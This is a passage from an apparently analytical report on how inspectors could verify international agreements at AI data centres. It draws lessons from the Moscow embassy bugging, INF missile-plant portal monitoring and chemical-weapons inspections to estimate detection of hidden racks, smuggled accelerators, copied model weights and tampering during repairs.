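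A data hall is not radioactive, so inspectors could return to most of it. But they could not easily look under a concrete floor or behind pipes that are cooling $2.4 billion of equipment. The agreement could require builders to stop for an inspection before they pour the floor, before they close the walls and ceilings, and before they install the racks. Inspectors could then seal the access panels to the spaces they had checked.

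Inspectors should check every opening in the hall's outer boundary and save random checks for the thousands of cables that stay inside it. If the boundary has 500 openings for pipes and cables and the operator has misused one of them, inspectors who check 50 at random have only a 10% chance of finding it.

Involving inspectors early also saves money. At the older Tokai plant, the first attempts to add safeguards after construction were unusable or inadequate. The IAEA received Rokkasho's preliminary design very early, but it did not yet know exactly what it needed, and the operator's contracts made changes very difficult. Johnson and Ehinger also say work on the inspectors' data system started much too late, which led to costly changes. A verifier that wants a data hall's cables to run in open trays, where a camera can see them, has to tell the operator before it signs the construction contracts.

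### The embassy in Moscow

The United States learned in Moscow how hard it is to inspect a building after a rival has built it. It began work on a new embassy there in 1979, using Soviet workers and materials. Its intelligence agencies believed they could neutralize any listening devices they found. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) describes how Soviet factories made the precast concrete parts off-site without American supervision. The Americans had signs of bugging by 1982 but did not stop the work and begin inspecting the building in earnest until the summer of 1985.

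By that time the walls, floors and roof were in place. Inspectors found that the Soviets had embedded devices throughout the structure. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who reviewed the project, said that the usual X-ray methods had missed them and that the Americans had needed a new kind of detector, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Millions Needed to Salvage New U.S. Moscow Embassy*. The builders had also put loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse scanners and altered steel reinforcing bars to work as transmitters, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) reports. One senator said experts would need two to five years just to determine whether they could neutralize the devices, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *SPYING. Panel*.

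The United States did not trust the building even after the Soviet side disclosed how it was bugged. In December 1991 the head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, gave the American ambassador the plans of the bugging system. The ambassador replied that people would assume the KGB head had held back a quarter of the devices. The United States eventually demolished the top floors and rebuilt them with its own materials and a largely American workforce. The embassy opened in 2000, at a cost of more than $370 million.

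The Soviets had been much stricter at their own new embassy in Washington. They used only concrete poured on site, inspected all materials before use and had about 30 people watching an average of 100 American workers. In Moscow, 20 to 30 Americans watched 600 to 800 Soviet workers. An architect who helped design the Washington complex said that the Soviets X-rayed "each inch of steel the night before it was put up", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bid to ‘Bug’ Soviet Embassy Told* (1987). He also said the Soviets had found American bugs in the walls of their apartment buildings, which gave them reason to be careful.

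Watching the work and materials in this way is called construction surveillance, and it is now a recognized job in the United States. NAVFAC Washington's *SCIF and SAPF Construction* (2022), a US Navy presentation on rooms for classified work, lists construction surveillance technicians and a construction security plan among its terms, and says the approval process starts in the planning phase.

At a data hall, inspectors would check materials on delivery, compare each day's work with the schedule and photograph every space before builders closed it. If the builder used prefabricated power or cooling modules, inspectors would have to visit the factory or take some of the modules apart. To match the Soviet staffing ratio, the verifier would need 150 watchers for 500 workers on site. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, they would cost $60 million over two years, or 2.5% of the value of the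 reference hall's equipment. That is within Cankaya's 10% ceiling but well above the 1% he would prefer.

The embassy's lessons apply more to hidden cables and transmitters than to hidden rooms. A listening device can fit inside a steel bar, whereas a room full of racks needs floor space, megawatts of power and a lot of cooling. Inspection after completion therefore still has a good chance of finding a hidden room. The verifier may never be confident that an old building is free of small devices, but it could instead ask the operator to build a new inner enclosure under supervision, much as the Americans rebuilt the top of their embassy.

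### Would inspectors find a hidden room?

If the operator secretly added a room 5% of the size of the reference hall, it would hold 2,160 accelerators in 30 racks and draw 3.9 MW. A verifier could look for it by scanning the building, comparing the power entering the building with the power the declared racks use, or measuring the heat that leaves.

If each rack needs 3 m² including its share of the aisles, the declared racks occupy 1,800 m² and the hidden ones 90 m². In a building 30 m wide, the hidden room would be a strip 3 m deep behind a false wall. A scanner accurate to 5 mm could easily reveal that much missing space if the inspectors also scanned the outside of the building and the rooms around the hall. They would still have to open the wall to see what was behind it.

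A room under the floor would be harder to find, because an ordinary scan would not show it. Inspectors could use ground-penetrating radar, which sends radio pulses into a surface and records the reflections. Jung and colleagues say the radar can reach up to 15 m into dry concrete or granite but sometimes reaches less than 1 m into wet clay. They also describe infrared cameras that can reveal hidden pipes by slight differences in temperature.

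To check the power balance, the verifier would put one meter on the incoming supply and others on the declared racks. With the hidden room running, 81.9 MW would enter and the declared racks would use 78 MW. A good billing meter is accurate to about 0.5%, which is 0.4 MW here. If the rack meters share an error of 1%, they add another 0.8 MW of error. The verifier also has to estimate the losses in transformers and backup batteries, and might be wrong by another 1 MW. In the worst case these errors add up to 2.2 MW, which is enough to hide about 17 racks but not the hidden room's 3.9 MW.

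Fluctuating loads cause little error if the verifier measures the hall's supply and the racks' consumption at the same time. If the hall's demand jumps by 20 MW and the meters' clocks differ by one second, the mismatch in a 15-minute average is at most 22 kW. A verifier with only a supply meter would have to assume how much power the declared racks were using, and the operator could offset a hidden load by running those racks 5% below their normal power. Meters on the racks prevent this. They also mean the verifier does not need to predict how much power a given workload should draw, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

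A power balance fails if the hidden room has its own supply, such as a backup generator or an undeclared cable from the next building. Diesel generators supplying 4 MW would burn roughly 24,000 liters of fuel a day, so guards at the gate might notice the tankers, but an underground cable would need no deliveries.

Measuring heat could reveal a room with its own power supply if the room shares the hall's cooling system. The verifier would calculate the heat from the flow and temperature of the cooling water:

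heat removed = water flow × heat capacity of water × temperature rise.

If the water warms by 10°C, carrying away 81.9 MW takes almost two tonnes of water a second, of which the hidden room accounts for 93 kg. An error of 1% in the flow and 0.2°C in the temperature rise would make the result uncertain by 3%, or 2.5 MW. Adding the rack meters' uncertainty of 0.8 MW gives 3.3 MW, slightly less than the hidden load. With a temperature error of 0.5°C, the total uncertainty would rise to 5.7 MW, which is more than the hidden load, so the measurements could not reliably reveal the room. Some heat also leaves through the air, where it is harder to measure. Water takes time to warm up, so the verifier would need to average its readings over hours.

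The table compares the three checks for several ways of hiding the same 30 racks.

| Where the racks are | Building scan | Power balance | Heat balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a false wall, on the hall's power and cooling | Shows missing space | Shows about 4 MW | Works only with good sensors |
| Behind a false wall, with separate power | Shows missing space | Shows nothing | Works only with good sensors |
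| Behind a false wall, with separate power and cooling | Shows missing space | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |
| In a nearby building, with separate power and cooling | Shows nothing unless it covers that building | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |
| In the open hall, in cabinets declared as storage | Shows only ordinary cabinets | Shows nothing, because the meters count the load | Shows nothing |

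Of the three methods, the scan is the best at finding a false wall, while the balances are useful mainly as a continuous check between visits. None of them reliably finds a room in a nearby building. To find one, the verifier would have to inspect the surrounding site and trace every cable that leaves the hall. Bean and colleagues describe a vehicle-mounted scanner that maps a whole nuclear site, including trenches and connections between buildings.

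### What a correct floor plan leaves unknown

The last row of the table shows the main limit of checking a building's shape. A scanner measures the outside of a cabinet and cannot detect whether it holds accelerators or hard drives. Power readings for each cabinet may help, because a cabinet declared as storage would look suspicious if it drew 130 kW. An inspector would need to open the cabinet to be certain.

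Inspectors can follow a fiber from end to end and confirm that it goes where the drawing shows, but they can't tell anything about the data it carries from its route. They also can't tell from the layout what software the accelerators run.

### Layouts as trade secrets

Operators may object that the drawings would reveal too much. A detailed layout could show a competitor how the company connects its accelerators and cools dense racks, and could help an attacker choose a target. The embassy case gives this worry some support. American blueprints identified almost every office by name, so the Soviets learned from them which rooms were sensitive, while Soviet drawings generally labeled rooms only as "office area".

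Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar concerns. Johnson and Ehinger recommend that operators hand over as little highly sensitive design information as possible and keep it at the plant, in a controlled area under both IAEA and state seals. Inspectors can often verify a sensitive feature indirectly, by watching a test or checking the equipment around it. But secrecy slows their work. Bean and colleagues found that reference documents were often locked away from where inspectors needed them.

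Most of the details the verifier needs about a data hall are not very secret. It has to know the exact position of every wall, door, duct and pipe opening, but it can treat each rack as a plain box with a declared size, power supply and set of cables. The parties could keep the full scan on site in joint custody, as with the camera pictures, and show inspectors only the changes above an agreed threshold.

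The operator would still have to reveal the hall's size, its power supply and the number of external cables. A rival could estimate some of this from satellite images anyway. But if the operator refuses to show where the openings are, the verifier cannot rely on the perimeter.

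## Watching the gates: from the Votkinsk missile plant to the loading dock

After the verifier has sealed every unused opening, a working hall still needs doors to let new racks and staff in and scrap out. A portal is a declared opening in the perimeter where somebody checks what crosses. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) watched the portals of each other's missile plants for almost 13 years without going inside.

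### Inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and stop making them. To check the production ban, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspectors could watch the gates 24 hours a day for up to 13 years and patrol the perimeter, but could not enter the plant. Neither country had accepted round-the-clock inspection of a weapons plant before.

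In July 1988, American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals whose plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

The Americans began patrolling Votkinsk's 4.7 km perimeter on their first day. Their compound stood about 50 yards from the main exit, next to the road and the railway line, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They watched the portal in shifts of four and always worked in pairs. Soviet escorts attended every measurement, and each side kept an original of the monthly report.

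Both teams started with little equipment. At Magna, Soviet inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod. The Americans at Votkinsk didn't have their traffic gates, closed-circuit television and infrared vehicle sensors working until June 1989. A verifier at a data hall could also start with people and simple tools and add sensors later.

The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, also restricted the layout of each site. A plant could have no more than two exits besides the main portal, and the inspecting side could put sensors on both. Aircraft could not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency.

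### How a shipment left the plant

Before a shipment reached the portal, the host had to tell the inspectors if it was large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage, and state whether it held a missile of at least that size.

Inspectors could weigh and measure any departing vehicle. If it was too small or too light to carry a banned missile, they had to let it go. If it was big and heavy enough but the host had declared that it held no such missile, they could look inside, and the host had to show that no large container held one. If the host had declared a missile, the inspectors could measure its canister and take an image of the contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look at the missile.

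The size threshold kept inspections manageable because inspectors did not have to search containers too small to hold a rocket stage. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left Magna each week. Soviet inspectors were looking for cargo more than 3.68 m long and 1.02 m in diameter, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage. The two governments reduced the length threshold to 3.25 m in December 1989.

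Votkinsk was harder because the plant still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25. Its first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20, and the two missiles traveled in similar canisters and railcars. The Americans worried that an SS-20 might leave inside an SS-25 canister. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Their second stages were 2.87 m and 3.07 m long, respectively, so inspectors had to detect a 20 cm difference inside a closed canister.

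Opening eight canisters a year was a deterrent, but a weak one against a single violation. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year (an assumed figure) and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10% chance of finding it. If eight were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 59%.

### CargoScan and the dispute of March 1990

The American solution was CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a cable pulled the car through the machine, which measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The US government did not consider its monitoring fully operational without CargoScan, and installation took until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived.

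Soviet officials then raised concerns about magnetic tape storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets worried the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and the images might reveal details of its design.

On March 1, 1990, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviets refused because they had not yet agreed that CargoScan was ready. The two sides moved the car into a building at the portal and watched it there while their governments talked. Lifflander writes that the Soviet guards put their weapons on the floor and that the two sides tossed a foam football around.

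On March 9 the plant announced that it would take the railcar away. The Americans protested and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Inspectors looked inside with a flashlight and saw three stages, which indicated an SS-25. Two more railcars with missiles left the same day after only a manual inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Unless someone opened those canisters too, the Americans had no direct evidence of what was inside.

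The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the agreement. Inspectors were scanning railcars by the end of March. Lifflander says the United States classed the incident as a treaty "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

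The parties to a data-hall agreement could avoid a similar dispute by settling in advance what each scanner records, who keeps the images and what happens when a scanner is out of service. At Votkinsk, the inspectors could fall back on their right to open a canister.

### Monitoring under START

INF monitoring ended at both sites on May 31, 2001, when the 13-year inspection rights expired. By then the Americans at Votkinsk were also working under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which covered long-range missiles. This monitoring began in January 1995 at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd in Ukraine, according to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US defense agency that ran the inspections. Monitoring at Pavlograd ended after five months. A Russian right to monitor a plant in Promontory, Utah, lapsed in April 2001,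 after the United States had stopped making the missile it covered.

Under START, monitors measured the canisters and read a unique identifier on each missile or its canister, without using X-rays. The host had to declare large items at least 30 minutes before they reached the portal, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*. If a vehicle was not declared to hold a missile, the host's escort could choose how to prove that it held none, which gave the host some control over what the monitors saw. The monitors might measure the vehicle, weigh it or look inside, and they could use another method if the first left doubt.

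The two sides later had to add a rule for railcars that left the plant only to turn around. Two monitors accompanied each car until it returned, and nobody could unload it. A loading dock would need rules for similar cases, such as a truck that arrives at the wrong bay or a delivery the operator refuses.

### Securing a site under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Inspectors may also need to watch the exits of a site where they have no permanent post. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of a site in that state. The inspectors must first secure the site by monitoring its exits.

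Under the procedure described in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the suspected state learns the site's location at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive in the country. It must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site no later than 12 hours after they arrive. In the United States, the American team hosting the inspectors would do the recording, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006).

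When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over the monitoring. They identify the vehicle exits, keep traffic logs, take photographs and video, and check under escort that nothing is leaving by another route. They can inspect departing vehicles, but the state may restrict what they see. If it does, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the vehicle is not involved in the suspected violation. All of this takes place in a band up to 50 m wide outside the perimeter.

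The state has up to 108 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to let them inside, and the two sides may spend some of that time arguing over where the perimeter should run. Without exit monitoring, the state could use those four and a half days to empty the site.

These rules would leave two large gaps at a data hall. The first is that monitoring can begin 24 hours or more after the state learns of the inspection, while a terabyte of model weights takes only about 17 minutes to copy at one gigabyte a second. The second is that inspectors have no right to search people or vehicles entering the site, or people and private cars leaving it. Those exemptions make sense for a chemical plant, where inspectors are looking for production equipment and bulk chemicals. At a data hall, someone could bring in undeclared accelerators by truck or carry out a drive in a pocket.

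Nobody has tried these rules in a real challenge inspection. No state has requested one since the convention entered into force in 1997, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), a report by the OPCW, which implements the convention. The OPCW still trains inspectors for these inspections, but 51 member states had not designated the points of entry its teams would use. Permanent monitoring is the better model for a data hall, with challenge inspections reserved for sites outside the regime.

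### Would the method work at a loading dock?

*Portal Monitoring Considerations for Treaty Verification Applications* (2025), a report involving several US national laboratories, bases portal monitoring on how the perimeter is defined, where the portals are and which sensors are used. Votkinsk had a closed boundary and few exits. Its missiles were too large to hide, and one measurement of the second stage could distinguish the banned missile without revealing the rest of the design. A data hall compares well on the boundary and the exits, but poorly on how hard the items are to hide and how easily one measurement can identify them without revealing the rest of their design.

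If the reference hall's racks stand in a room of 30 by 60 m, the room's walls total 180 m, far less than Votkinsk's 4.7 km perimeter. START inspectors could have sensing cable on a plant's fence to show where somebody had breached it (the US State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment* describes a Soviet version). A hall's solid walls are easier to guard than a fence, but they have to stop much smaller objects. An accelerator may fit through a gap the width of a hand, and a memory card could fit through a crack. The verifier also has to watch the roof, because a drone could carry an accelerator away from an open hatch.

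Limiting the number of portals should also be practical. The hall could use one loading dock and one staff entrance and keep its emergency exits sealed. That is within the INF limit of three exits, although a campus with many halls would need a lot of staff to monitor them all.

Size is a much bigger problem. Suppose a full rack weighs 1.5 tonnes, a server 30 kg and an accelerator with its heat sink 3 kg. If inspectors set the threshold at the size of a rack, they could clear most traffic quickly, but an operator could take racks apart and carry out the pieces. To catch single accelerators, inspectors would have to check every crate, toolbox and backpack. No size threshold would be low enough for a memory card, which can hold a terabyte and is about as big as a fingernail.

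An accelerator also lacks a convenient signature, since when switched off it is much like other dense circuit boards. An X-ray could help inspectors pick out boxes that contain large processors or heat sinks, which they could then open to read the serial numbers. But the image might also reveal the layout of an unreleased server, and the Soviets had a similar worry about CargoScan. The machine could instead report only whether a box needs opening, while the image stays in joint custody.

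A drive is even harder to inspect, because it looks the same whatever it holds. An encrypted copy of the weights looks like random data, so even an inspector who plugs the drive in may be unable to tell whether it holds a model or a harmless backup. Inspectors can enforce a ban on all storage devices leaving the hall, but they can't check a rule that bans only the ones holding weights.

INF inspectors checked only what left the plants because they were looking for newly made missiles. Checking what leaves a data hall helps keep declared chips in place, but inspectors would also need to check arrivals to keep out undeclared ones.

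Arrivals are easier to check in one respect, because the verifier can insist on a receiving room outside the sealed area. Inspectors would open each crate there, compare the serial numbers with the delivery papers and add the accelerators to their list before anything enters the hall. Each day of delay would cost about $2,700 for a $4 million rack with a four-year working life. Inspectors would also have to check other deliveries, since an operator could hide accelerators inside a replacement cooling unit. They would need to stop incoming drives too, which could carry a forbidden model ready to run.

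| Crossing | What inspectors can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New racks and servers arriving | Serial numbers and the contents of each crate | Undeclared parts inside an approved server |
| Other goods arriving | X-ray, followed by opening suspicious items | Accelerators built into ordinary equipment |
| Equipment leaving | Identity, weight and contents | A genuine repair used as cover |
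| People entering or leaving | Bags, metal objects and large changes in weight | Memory cards and very small drives |

### The exit controls operators already use

Large data-center operators have their own reasons to check what leaves, since their equipment is expensive and customers expect their data to stay private. Staff commonly pass through badge readers and a small vestibule that admits one person at a time. Some operators also screen people with metal detectors when they leave the server floor. Equipment typically carries an asset tag and needs approved paperwork before a guard will let it out. Many operators wipe or shred old drives on site so that no readable data leaves.

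A verifier could build on these habits. Staff would not find a bag search strange, and the operator's removal paperwork could also serve as a declaration like the one the host made at Votkinsk. On-site shredding is especially useful because it leaves the operator little excuse to take any drive out of the hall.

But the guards still work for the operator, which can tell them to look away or edit the log afterwards. The verifier would therefore need its own sensors and staff at the same doors. It might share the operator's X-ray machine if it could run unannounced tests with sample objects and record the results independently.

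Metal detectors are also less useful for smaller objects. A 3 kg accelerator with a metal heat sink should set off almost any of them. A memory card contains so little metal that a detector sensitive enough to find it would probably also respond to zippers and dental work.

### 2,160 accelerators or one drive

Suppose an operator wants to move 5% of the reference hall's accelerators, or 2,160 of them, to a secret site. If it carries them out one at a time and each exit has an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance that inspectors discover at least one of the first *n* exits is

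1 − 0.9ⁿ.

After 22 exits, the chance of discovery is about 90%. If the operator spread the removals over a year, it would make about six a day and reach the 22nd exit on the fourth day, with almost 99% of the accelerators still in the hall. Even checks that caught only about one exit in a thousand would give inspectors a 90% chance of discovering the scheme by the end of the year.

A thief who wants the model's weights only has to leave once, carrying a drive. With the same 10% chance of detection, the thief would succeed 90% of the time. Inspectors would have to find the drive nine times out of ten to detect this theft as reliably as very weak checks detect the theft of accelerators.

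The table shows how the result depends on the number of trips.

| What leaves the hall | Exits needed | Chance of at least one detection, at 10% per exit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,160 accelerators, one at a time | 2,160 | Almost 100% |
| The same accelerators in 540 servers | 540 | Almost 100% |
| The same accelerators in 30 racks, one at a time | 30 | 96% |
| The same accelerators, loose in one truck | 1 | 10% |
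| One drive holding the model's weights | 1 | 10% |

Inspectors should search every truck thoroughly and save random checks for people and hand luggage. At 3 kg each, 2,160 accelerators weigh about 6.5 tonnes, which a single large truck can carry, so a cheating operator would prefer one big shipment to thousands of small ones. Searching every truck is feasible with only a few trucks a day, and a thorough search is very unlikely to miss 6.5 tonnes of electronics.

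The calculation also assumes that the exits are independent. Cankaya's warning about tricks that an operator has tested in secret applies at the gate too. If there is a 20% chance that the operator has found a method that always works, such as bribing the whole inspection team, the chance of discovery cannot exceed 80%, however many trips the operator makes. Rotating the inspectors and changing the checks without notice would make such a method harder to find. If the operator passes off the accelerators as faulty parts, inspectors might see every one leave without recognizing a violation.

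Under Cankaya's condition for deterrence, an operator that is almost certain to be caught will hold back if the loss from getting caught is just above the expected gain. At a 10% chance of detection, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain. For a model that took years and billions of dollars to develop, the agreement may have no penalty that large.

Hardware is also easier to verify because removing it leaves a gap. Inspectors who miss an accelerator at the door can still find the empty slot at the next count. Copying a model leaves no gap, and the thief can make more copies outside without returning to the hall. Weights can also leave by cable, bypassing the gate.

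This weakness matters for other parts of a verification system. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could monitor all use of a model by using strong security to keep its weights inside one data center and watching that data center closely. This would work only if no copy of the weights has left, which gate checks alone cannot guarantee.

### Where tags and scales would help

Tags would speed up checks on declared equipment. START monitors read the identifiers on missiles or their canisters, and inspectors could similarly put a tamper-evident tag on each server and accelerator when it arrives. A reader at the dock would then match a departing server to the operator's declaration in seconds. But the lack of a signal at the door would be weak evidence that no equipment was leaving, because a thief could remove a radio tag or wrap it in metal foil. Tags are more useful against smuggling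 into the hall. If every declared accelerator has one, an untagged accelerator found during a random check is either a violation or a mistake that the operator must explain.

Scales can quickly detect a missing or extra rack but are less useful for small items. If a truck scale reads in 20 kg steps, an operator might hide six accelerators in each truck without clearly changing the reading. With ten trucks a week, that would be 3,120 accelerators a year, more than the 2,160 in the example. Inspectors should therefore weigh crates separately on smaller scales. Under START, the inspected side supplied the vehicle scales, so a verifier under the same arrangement would want to test them with its own reference weights.

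Inspectors could also weigh people on the way in and out. Meals and drinks might change someone's weight by a kilogram during a shift, so a hidden 3 kg accelerator would probably stand out, but a 100 g drive would not. To reduce that risk, the verifier could require staff to leave all personal electronics outside and work in clothes without pockets, though a determined person could still swallow a memory card.

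## Repairs, escorts and re-verification

Gate checks and rack seals work best when people rarely need to go inside. How often they must enter depends mainly on how often hardware breaks, and in large AI clusters some hardware breaks every day.

### How often something fails

The best-known public count of interruptions during AI training comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. The accelerators in such a job work in lockstep, so one fault can stop them all. At the same rate per accelerator, the reference hall's 43,200 accelerators would have about 20 interruptions a day.

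More recent figures are in the same range. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that a later Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and they estimate that a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 accelerator-related failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504. The AI company Reflection recorded 99 failures in about four weeks on 10,500 accelerators of Nvidia's GB300 generation, which come in racks of 72 like those in the reference hall. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses these records to study recovery and does not present them as a failure rate, so any rate scaled from them is only a rough guide.

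| Source | Accelerators | Events reported | Scaled to the reference hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 20 a day |
| Salpekar and colleagues, past job | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 12 a day, at eight accelerators per server |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 35 a day |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 26 a day |
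| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 10,500 | 99 in about 28 days | 15 a day |

The highest figure is about three times the lowest, partly because the sources count different things and partly because of chance. The 504-accelerator cluster had only 17 events, which is consistent with anything from about 15 to 42 failures a day in the reference hall.

### Which faults need a visit

Many interruptions end without anyone touching the hardware. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two very different estimates of the share of failures resolved by restarting on the same hardware: 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of a 256-accelerator cluster. The remaining failures need a reset, a repair or a new part, and an operator can often do a reset remotely. If the reference hall has 20 interruptions a day, at most about five to 15 of them would therefore need a technician.

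Meta's breakdown of 678 interruptions leads to a similar answer. Accelerator memory caused 155 of them, devices on the servers' internal data bus 122, faulty accelerator computation 50, network switches and cables 36, drives 30, and cooling two. The categories that name a physical part make up about 60% of the total, which would be 12 a day in the reference hall. Even this probably overstates the number of repairs, because Salpekar and colleagues attribute a growing number of the drive failures to a firmware bug and traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to only seven machines.

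Estimates for network links vary more. *MCCL* (2026) repeats a calculation that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have its first link failure within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average. At that rate, which is only an illustration, the reference hall would have about 24 link failures a day with one link per accelerator. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Alibaba measured a failure rate of 0.057% per month for links between servers and rack switches, or about 25 failures a month in the reference hall.

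Power faults can be much more disruptive. Reflection had several that made its entire fleet unusable, and it attributes most of its sudden server crashes to power problems. But an operator could design the hall with much of the equipment that supplies power and pumps coolant outside the sealed area, so that electricians and plumbers could do many of their jobs without entering it.

Reported hardware failure rates support an estimate of roughly ten repairs a day. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had failure rates of 2–5% a month and sent many of the failures to vendors for repair. If those rates are per server, the reference hall's 10,800 servers would have seven to 18 failures a day. A new hall could have far more. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that dealing with recurring problems cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. If these rates are also per server,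 the reference hall would go from 216 failures a day to 11.

The examples below assume 10 failed servers and 20 visits a day. Visits outnumber failures because technicians sometimes have to come back and some broken parts, such as a redundant fan, need replacing even though they never interrupted a job.

### One part swap

Suppose a server in rack 212 reports memory errors it cannot correct. The operator's software takes it out of service and tries a restart, then a power cycle. If neither works, the operator sends the verifier a request that identifies the server, the fault, the replacement and the technician, with the error log attached. An operator could forge a log or damage a server on purpose, but the logs would at least let the verifier compare the hall's failure rate with those elsewhere.

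The replacement comes from a locked cage of spares that inspectors have already checked at the dock. Before anyone goes to the rack, the operator wipes the faulty server's memory and shuts it down. The verifier's escorts then photograph the seal on the rack door, compare the photo with the reference picture and open the seal.

Opening the door exposes the rest of the rack as well as the faulty server. A GB300 rack has 18 compute trays, each with four accelerators, and nine switch trays, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). If inspectors had to reread all 72 accelerator serial numbers after each visit, at 30 seconds each, they would need 36 minutes per visit, or 12 hours a day across all visits. With a separate seal on each tray, they would only have to check the four accelerators in the tray that was opened, which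 takes two minutes. The hall would need 16,200 seals, which would cost $1.6 million at about $100 each, the price of a COBRA fiber-optic seal. That is reasonable for a hall with $2.4 billion of equipment.

The escorts next check the new server's identity. A label is easy to copy, so each accelerator should also prove who made it by signing a random number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signature cannot show whether somebody has added a component beside the chip, so the escorts could also weigh every replacement and X-ray a few. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a research post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that specialists already find counterfeit electronics by comparing X-ray images with those of a genuine part. It suggests that inspectors look for things like an undeclared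 hard drive, which an operator could use to get around scheduled memory wipes.

The technician puts the old server straight into a container, and both sides seal it. Staff later remove its drives and shred them inside the hall while both sides watch. The accelerators' working memory loses its contents without power, but the circuit boards carry small permanent memory chips for firmware, which could hold stolen data. Destroying the boards as well would be safest, but it is expensive. At $4 million for a rack of 72, each accelerator represents about $56,000 of equipment, so destroying ten a day would cost roughly $200 million a year.

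The operator will therefore want to send most faulty accelerators back to the manufacturer. The verifier can keep each one on its list until the manufacturer confirms its arrival. If the manufacturer is on the operator's side, its confirmation is weak evidence, and the verifier should assume that the chip could be running somewhere else. A simple compromise is to drill through chips before they leave if nobody intends to repair them.

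The new server still has to pass a test. Reflection tests every repaired server for two to two and a half hours, stressing the processors and the connections between them. The escorts can put a temporary seal on the tray during the test, because a failure would mean opening it again. Once the server passes, they attach and photograph the permanent seal and add the new serial numbers to the record, which both sides sign. The test uses at most ten chip-hours, but the operator should declare them so that its compute accounts balance.

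### Escorts and the two-person rule

The escorts' job resembles one that the American military has long given to people who handle nuclear weapons. U.S. Air Force Instruction 91-104 (2013) describes a "Two-Person Concept", which is meant to stop anyone acting alone from doing something wrong or unauthorized to a weapon or a critical component. A separate Air Force instruction requires at least two authorized people to be present, each able to recognize an incorrect procedure in the task. An older instruction, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, lets an unqualified person into a restricted zone only for a specific task and only when escorted by a two-person team.

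The requirement that each person can recognize a mistake is hard to meet in a data hall. A guard with no technical training might watch a technician plug a cable into the wrong port on a switch without realizing it. Escorts would need to know the type of rack well enough to follow a repair, and would need retraining with each new generation of hardware.

The two-person rule protects against a lone thief, a disgruntled employee or an honest mistake. It does not protect against two people working together, which is the main threat in a data hall. The Air Force can assume that most of its staff are loyal, so a traitor would have to find an accomplice. Because an operator that wants to cheat can order two of its employees to do it, the verifier has to count them as one person.

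At least one member of the pair must therefore work for the verifier. The operator has reason to worry that this person might plant a bug in an open server or copy something from a screen. Cankaya suggests that the operator could insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch each other. A sensible arrangement would be one technician from the operator and two escorts from different countries. Only the technician would touch the servers, and only the escorts would touch the seals.

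Even the best escorts can miss things. A technician might slip a memory card into a sleeve while they are looking at a serial number. Escorts also cannot see what was hidden inside a replacement part before it reached the hall.

### Checking a sample

Thorough checks take too long to perform after every visit, so the verifier has to choose a sample. If a fraction *p* of the items have a flaw and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one flaw is

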